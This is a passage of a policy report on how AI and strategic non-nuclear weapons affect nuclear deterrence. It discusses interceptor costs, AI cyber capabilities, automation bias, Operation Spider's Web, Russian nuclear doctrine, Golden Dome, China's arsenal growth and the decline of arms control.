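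The figures do not quite support this. The fall in price in the example is a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by "an order of magnitude", or tenfold. That would only bring the interceptor level with the missile. (The longer analysis speaks more loosely of "orders of magnitude".)

Even a tenfold cost cut looks difficult based on the accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, the two launch companies Pimpale uses as evidence. Research and development makes up 28–48% of their spending, and administration and sales make up another 21–22%. If AI eliminated all of these costs, total spending would fall by roughly half to two-thirds. The rest of the tenfold cut would have to come from production, which involves welding, materials and purchased parts. Pimpale argues that parts could become much cheaper too, because a navigation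 sensor for a satellite can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. But the price is high partly because manufacturers sell so few, and a country that ordered 100,000 interceptors could spread the design costs over all of them with or without AI.

Large savings are still possible. AI could also shorten development and find designs that engineers would have missed. The assumption that AI will automate most programming is barely speculative now. Pimpale is less sure about hardware design, and accepts that experiments will eventually determine how fast development can go, however capable the models become.

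The two sides disagree less about sensing than about how quickly each country could act. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to become able to disarm a rival, and expects it to defeat new countermeasures faster than the rival could devise them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect governments to notice a build-up on that scale and respond, often cheaply. They agree, though, that dangerous "windows" could open if AI improved faster than governments could adapt. A hundred thousand interceptors would be hard to hide, but a rival could not see software that makes better use of satellite images a country already collects. The rival would have to guess, and Futter and Zala's argument from perception gives reason to expect that it would assume the worst.

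### Command systems and cyberattacks

American nuclear command and control consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and communications links. AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts, but it would make little difference to a bunker 700 metres underground, which is protected by its depth rather than by secrecy. Cyber operations are harder to assess. Winter-Levy thinks AI could help an intruder disrupt warnings or delay orders, which might give the rest of an attack more time. Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack a warning system outright, and expects delay and confusion instead.

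AI models are quickly getting better at cyberattacks. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed rapid advances up to February 2026, and further jumps after that from two newer models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself on a simulated network. These networks have no active defenders or defensive tools, and models are not penalized for setting off alerts.

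Other tests use real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of an OpenAI model, reports that the model succeeded on 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved none in the most difficult category.

None of these results shows that anyone can disable a nuclear command system. States protect these systems with separate networks, varied software and different radio frequencies, and some parts may not be digital. An intruder who entered one network would still have to stop every launch order at a chosen moment, using tools that nobody could test on the real target. Some countries have also planned for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country is destroyed.

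Governments may still worry, because a government that does not know what a rival's models can do will be less sure that its orders would get through. Some evidence also suggests that people would use such an advantage. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which many teams that had a cyber weapon against an opponent's nuclear command system chose to use it. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of those teams also launched a nuclear attack.

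### Fear and automation

Measures that protect an arsenal can also make it more dangerous. Winter-Levy points out that launchers have more accidents when they drive faster, and that a government worried about its communications may let lower-ranking officers decide whether to fire. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, similarly argues that the less confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the more likely it is to adopt AI in dangerous ways.

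If he is right, SNNW could lead to a nuclear war that begins with a software fault. A government that fears precise missiles, cyberattacks and interceptors expects to have very little time to respond. It may then want software that recognises an attack faster, nuclear-armed drones that can stay at sea for months, or a system that fires if the leaders are dead. Because these are meant to preserve its ability to retaliate, the government may accept a higher risk of malfunction than a more secure rival would, including the risk that a false alarm triggers a nuclear launch when no one has attacked.

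AI is difficult to train for early warning because there are no records of real nuclear attacks, so developers have to use simulated ones. Human supervision helps only if the supervisors are willing to doubt the machine. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was an error. Someone with more faith in the computer might have passed the warning on. Psychologists call excessive trust in automated systems automation bias, and Horowitz expects it to be worst in the early years of a technology, before users have learned its limits.

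Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may be more tempted by automation than the United States, and points to Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers. He also says that the evidence to test his claim does not yet exist. Russia is a poor test because it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, and Horowitz links its interest in these weapons to conventional inferiority. He also notes that autocrats may want automated weapons because they distrust their own officers, a motive unrelated to SNNW.

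Governments also have reasons for restraint. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders do not like giving up control over when a war escalates. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a launch, but that AI will raise the risk of nuclear war through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of events. A frightened government also has safer options, such as decoys. Horowitz's claim plausibly describes the temptation governments face, but not how often they will give in to it.

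### Would an automated threat work?

A government might also automate its nuclear weapons to frighten others. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. Fear would not stop a machine, so a leader who hands it the decision may be more convincing, much like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with British respondents. They described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In the first version, the warning does not mention nuclear weapons. In the others, Putin explicitly threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon, either by deciding to do so himself or through an AI system that would fire automatically. They ran the experiment on two samples of the public and one of Members of Parliament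 (MPs). The table compares the automated threat with the one Putin would carry out himself.

| Respondents | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Opposition to defying it | Belief that Russia might fire by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher | Higher | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
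| 117 MPs, 2024 | No clear difference (39% against 38.5%) | Slightly higher | No clear difference |

For the second public sample, the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. They used this milder wording for the MPs too.

Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first sample, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Explicit threats also increased respondents' support for military spending and reduced their support for disarmament, so a government that made one might later be worse off for it.

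The results for MPs are the most relevant and the most puzzling. MPs did not find the automated threat more believable, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought it easier to explain backing down. The result could also be partly due to chance, since there were only 117 respondents and the effect was small.

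The experiment measured how the target of a threat might react, not whether fear of SNNW makes a government automate. It also told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on, and real governments may lack that confirmation. The system in the scenario is also more aggressive than the best-known real precedent, the Soviet Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand. Most accounts say that Perimeter looked for signs of a nuclear attack and for a loss of contact with the leadership, and then passed authority to officers in a bunker. The system in the experiment would fire at the first sign of NATO aircraft or missiles, which would make a false alarm far more dangerous.

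### Using AI to restore stability

Zala does not think AI is only a threat. He lectured on the subject in November 2023, as announced in Australian National University's *Should AI Stay or Should AI Go?* (2023), and published an article with the same main title in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs* in 2024. He summarised the article for Toni Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), a policy report funded by the Australian government. He argues that the risks of AI in nuclear command and control can be understood only in the context of SNNW, which have already made deterrence more fragile. He distinguishes the danger of letting machines decide to fire from the danger of letting them inform the people who decide. The first has prompted pledges of human control, and Zala wants governments to examine the second just as carefully. He wants that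 examination to include non-nuclear weapons and the warning systems of allies without nuclear weapons.

He also thinks AI could make a state more confident that its forces would survive, for instance by recognising unusual patterns. By Horowitz's reasoning, that confidence would reduce the temptation to automate. More concretely, Winter-Levy suggests that Russia and China could use underwater sensors to protect their submarines close to home.

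Other writers most often mention better warning as a benefit of AI. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that AI could strengthen deterrence by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that it might give leaders more time to decide, which would greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation. Software could provide that time by recognising a launch sooner or ruling out a false alarm. But leaders who trust their warning system may also be more willing to fire before any incoming missile has landed.

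In another brief for Erskine's report, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes propose that AI could help leaders in a crisis see that an opponent is acting out of fear. The Soviet Union once tried something loosely similar with VRYAN, a computer program meant to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that officials fed it selective data that matched what they already believed about American aggression, and that it contributed to the Soviet war scare of 1983.

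Zala would address the problem of warning by limiting what governments do with it. He would prioritize uses such as calculating how forces should evade an incoming attack and checking compliance with arms control agreements. A country that responds to a false alarm by moving its submarines can recover from the mistake, but a rival may see the movement and mistake it for preparation to attack.

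## Have events since 2021 supported the argument?

In 2021, Futter and Zala sketched four ways in which a third nuclear age might develop, rather than a single forecast, and ranked them loosely by likelihood and danger. One scenario could follow another, and they thought restraint might come only after a period of arms racing, as it did in the Cold War. They did not say what would count as evidence for each scenario, so this report derives the tests in the last column of the table from their descriptions.

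| Scenario | Futter and Zala's view in 2021 | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Arms racing in both nuclear weapons and SNNW | Most likely | Governments enlarge or redesign their arsenals to get past an opponent's SNNW |
| Temporary advantage for one state, probably the United States | Highly destabilising | One state can credibly threaten another's second-strike capability, and takes more risks because of it |
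| Restraint | Least dangerous, but hard to make permanent | Agreements or lasting habits limit SNNW |
| SNNW displace nuclear weapons | Least likely | Nuclear powers rely on SNNW instead and let their arsenals shrink |

Rising warhead numbers do not support the first scenario by themselves, because a government can want more warheads for many reasons. Futter and Zala also expected this scenario to produce few new nuclear powers, since a small new arsenal would be an easy target. No country has acquired nuclear weapons since North Korea did, so the absence of new nuclear powers after 2021 is weak evidence for the scenario.

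### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, destroyed Russian nuclear-capable bombers with drones that cost $600 to $1,000 each. *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, a report by the American think tank CSIS, describes the method. Over about 18 months, the SBU smuggled some 150 small drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on cargo trucks. Russian drivers who did not know what they were carrying parked the trucks near air bases. The cabin roofs opened by remote control, 117 drones took off, and pilots outside Russia controlled them through Russia's mobile phone network. Air defences had almost no time to react. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

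Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, but outside estimates were lower. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* cites analysts at Janes, a defence intelligence company, who confirmed that at least 22 were destroyed or heavily damaged. American officials thought Ukraine had hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia to Repair Damaged Bombers, Deputy Foreign Minister Says* (2025). In the same article, the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, denied that Russia had lost any. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, put the probable losses at 11 bombers and a cargo plane. Seven of the bombers were intercontinental-range Tu-95s and four were shorter-range Tu-22M3s.

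AI seems to have played a small part. In a statement quoted by National Security Journal, the SBU said its drones combined AI algorithms with manual control. CSIS thinks image-recognition software probably helped the pilots aim at weak points such as fuel tanks, and that Ukraine may have trained it on Soviet bombers in a museum. But CSIS found no public confirmation that any drone attacked autonomously, and CEPA, another think tank, found no direct evidence that AI guided the final dives. Ukraine also didn't need AI to find the bombers, because they stood in the open where commercial satellites could photograph them.

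According to Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin told him "very strongly" that he would have to respond to Ukraine's drone attack (BBC, *Putin will seek revenge for Ukraine drone attack, warns Trump*). Russia responded with a conventional attack on Kyiv, using about 400 drones and 40 missiles. It also moved its bombers. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) found from satellite images that most of the Tu-95s had gathered at Ukrainka in the Far East, while the newer Tu-160s were scattered among several bases. In this small but concrete case, non-nuclear weapons changed how a nuclear power deploys part of its nuclear force.

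In this case, a country with no nuclear weapons used hobbyist technology against one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Futter and Zala had a somewhat different case in mind. They expected strategic non-nuclear weapons to affect countries with small arsenals first, and they were mostly thinking of expensive weapons held by major powers.

### Why Russia did not use nuclear weapons

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated the New START arms control treaty and was later deputy secretary general of NATO, cites the raid as evidence that nuclear deterrence "is not working" in Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Russia had warned that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, and Ukraine attacked them anyway. She adds that Iran has fired missiles at Israel, including at the Dimona nuclear reactor in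 March 2026, and that India and Pakistan fought each other in 2025.

Nuclear weapons have never prevented every conventional attack, however. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Gottemoeller accepts that nuclear weapons still discourage Russia and NATO from fighting each other. Her examples better support the narrower claim that threats to answer limited conventional attacks with nuclear weapons are not very believable.

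The raid is also a weak test of what Futter and Zala feared. Ukraine could not have followed it with a disarming strike, and it had no nuclear weapons that Russia might have wanted to destroy first. Russia's missiles and submarines were never at risk. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that these carry about 1,600 deployed warheads, while about 200 are stored at bomber bases. Russia listed 540 deployed launchers in 2022, in the last figures it released under New START, so seven bombers amounted to just over 1% of them.

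Moscow also had an obvious explanation for the attack, because it had been using the bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine. In *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, Starchak (2025) argues that this had made the bombers conventional weapons in practice, so attacking them no longer risked nuclear retaliation. That may be right for a war like this one. It would be rash to assume the same if American missiles had destroyed those seven aircraft, since Starchak thinks Russia's nuclear doctrine is aimed at the United States.

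The raid is evidence against the idea that any conventional attack on nuclear forces leads quickly to nuclear use, but Futter and Zala did not hold that view. It does not show what a government would do if another nuclear power were steadily destroying its missiles and submarines.

### Radars and a four-day conflict

Ukraine's attacks on two Russian early-warning radars in May 2024 came closer to the systems Russia would need for retaliation. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that satellite images showed damage to at least one radar at Armavir, east of Crimea, but none to the radar at Orsk, near Kazakhstan. Ukraine said the radars monitored its forces. James Acton calculated that the Armavir radar could detect Ukrainian ballistic missiles only over a narrow area that includes Crimea, and that the Orsk radar, which faces the Middle East and western China,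 was of little use in the war.

Washington complained to Kyiv about the attacks, fearing that Moscow would see them as an attempt to blind its nuclear warning system. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator, speculated publicly that the United States might have directed them. Russia threatened only an "asymmetrical response", but Washington's complaint and Rogozin's speculation fit the worry about misread attacks better than anything in Spider's Web does. The United States had to consider how Russia would interpret conventional attacks that Ukraine had carried out for its own reasons.

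India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fought in May 2025 after gunmen killed 26 tourists in Kashmir. India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan for the first time, Pakistan fired conventional ballistic missiles at India for the first time, and both sides attacked with drones. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) found that both tried to limit the escalation, that there were fewer open nuclear threats than in many earlier crises, and that American diplomacy played a major part in ending the fighting.

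The most worrying moment may have been India's attack on Nur Khan air base, which is near Pakistan's Joint Staff Headquarters and the headquarters of the organisation that manages the country's nuclear weapons. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* uses the attack to show how unpredictable escalation can be. Still, there is no sign that India was trying to disarm Pakistan, and the fighting lasted only four days.

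In August 2025, Pakistan announced a new army command for conventional rockets, and India announced a national air and missile defence programme. Each government was responding to non-nuclear weapons with more of them. Futter and Zala expected this response in their first scenario, but it could also be an early step towards their fourth. Neither country has offered to give up any nuclear weapons in return.

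### Official doctrine

Governments had begun to treat SNNW attacks as a matter for nuclear policy before 2021. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, and their warning systems. The 2022 review was more cautious but still gave nuclear weapons a role in deterring a narrow range of severe non-nuclear attacks.

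Russia's 2024 doctrine lists five conditions in which it might use nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues give them in full, and three concern conventional or other non-nuclear threats:

- enemy action against critical state or military facilities that would disrupt a nuclear response
- conventional aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus
- reliable information that a massive attack by aircraft, missiles or drones has crossed the Russian border

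The 2020 version had a clause similar to the first of these, but no drone clause. It also set a higher threshold for responding to conventional aggression, which had to threaten the existence of the state. Both versions list missile defences and precise non-nuclear weapons among the dangers that nuclear deterrence is meant to counter.

These documents are good evidence that Futter and Zala identified a real concern, and that it is not confined to academics. They are weaker evidence of change, because much of the language predates the 2021 article. A government also risks little by threatening a nuclear response on paper. Kristensen and colleagues could not tell whether the Russian military had changed its plans, and they attribute the 2024 revision mainly to the war in Ukraine.

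### Golden Dome

In January 2025, Trump ordered work on a missile shield for the whole United States, which his administration later named Golden Dome. In the order, he described existing policy as limited to rogue states and accidental launches, and called for a defence against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". This ended the two-tier system that proponents of missile defence had envisaged. He also called for interceptors in space and ways to defeat missiles before launch, the same combination of offence and defence that Futter and Zala warned about.

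Trump said in May 2025 that Golden Dome would cost $175 billion and would be working before he left office. The Congressional Budget Office had just estimated that the space-based interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, for a constellation able to stop one or two missiles from a country like North Korea. On those figures, the plan is more an ambition than a threat to Russia's arsenal. *Strategic Assessment 2025*, from the US National Defense University's NDU Press, similarly predicts that Golden Dome will challenge deterrence by retaliation but not yet replace it with deterrence by denial.

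In a joint statement on 8 May 2025, Russia and China called the project deeply destabilising, accused Washington of denying the link between offensive and defensive weapons, and objected in particular to the plans to destroy missiles before launch. China's foreign ministry later urged the United States to abandon the system. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder, calling the system a sovereign matter for the United States and a reason to resume talks.

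This episode is the best support since 2021 for the claim that planners act on what a rival might build, but it does not show that Golden Dome has caused anyone to build more nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues attribute Russia's nuclear modernisation partly to a long-held Russian belief that American missile defences will one day threaten the country's ability to retaliate. They also cite prestige, the desire for parity with the United States and the weakness of Russia's conventional forces. The modernisation is behind schedule. In May 2026, the Sarmat, a heavy missile that Russia had meant to introduce in 2018, made its first known successful flight in four years. The large increase in shorter-range nuclear weapons that American commanders predicted in 2020 has not happened.

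SNNW are not an obvious cause of the other recent increases either. Kristensen and colleagues link Russia's nuclear programmes, nuclear threats and war in Ukraine to the decisions by Britain, France and the United States to enlarge their arsenals.

### China's build-up

China is a bigger test of the first scenario. In 2020, the Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads. In its 2024 report, the Pentagon raised that estimate to more than 600 and said it expected more than 1,000 by 2030. In 2021, independent researchers found about 300 new missile silos under construction in China's northern deserts.

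Hiim, Fravel and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, used Chinese-language sources to argue that China was responding to the United States. Chinese strategists worried that American missile defences, conventional weapons and nuclear forces could together undermine China's ability to retaliate. They also believed that Washington had become more willing to use nuclear weapons first in a war over Taiwan. Only part of this explanation concerns SNNW.

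Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment puts more weight on politics. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) argues that Chinese leaders see a large arsenal as general leverage that would make Washington accept China's rise and treat the country with more respect. On this account, they did not start from a precise calculation of how many warheads would survive an attack.

China's silos are consistent with several explanations. Hundreds of them would make a disarming strike much harder, which makes sense as a response to SNNW but equally as a response to American nuclear missiles. They are also very visible, which suits a government that wants leverage. The timing slightly favours Zhao's explanation. The United States had been improving its precision weapons and missile defences for two decades while China kept a small arsenal, and the rapid expansion came after relations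 had worsened and Xi Jinping had consolidated power.

If fear of a disarming strike drives China's build-up, US limits on SNNW might slow it, but they would probably achieve little if Beijing mainly wants status. Washington has not tried such limits, and Golden Dome makes it less likely that it will.

### Restraint

Futter and Zala proposed that governments limit new weapons before deploying them widely, and strike bargains in which each side gives up a different kind of weapon. They also suggested lower alert levels, more reliable early warning, a hotline linking all the nuclear powers and norms against using some SNNW. They thought negotiators might do better to start with the most dangerous routes to nuclear war than with lists of weapons. Their boldest idea was a unilateral American freeze on SNNW, which they called "at least thinkable" if Washington saw it as a way to avoid an expensive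 arms race.

Governments have mostly moved away from arms control. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. New START also had a few provisions that affected strategic non-nuclear weapons. For instance, it counted conventional warheads on long-range ballistic missiles and banned converting missile silos to hold interceptors.

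In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, but warned that American interceptors in space could undo the arrangement. His warning supports Futter and Zala's claim that governments can no longer negotiate over nuclear weapons in isolation. The United States rejected the offer after the treaty expired, and an American official called the treaty a "bad deal". Russia has indicated that it will observe the limits for now, but inspectors cannot check. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Russia could in theory increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60% by putting more warheads on existing missiles and bombers.

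The main success for restraint concerns AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement has no means of verification and does not cover missile defences, conventional strikes, cyber operations or the software that informs a leader's decision.

Talks on SNNW have barely begun. Yuri Ushakov, an aide to Putin, said in May 2025 that Moscow and Washington had discussed arms control after New START but had not agreed to negotiate, as Liang reports. A year later, no new treaty had replaced New START. The closest thing to a working limit on SNNW is India and Pakistan's promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. The two countries exchange lists of these facilities every New Year's Day. Gottemoeller wants all nuclear powers to make a similar pledge and extend it to military nuclear sites.
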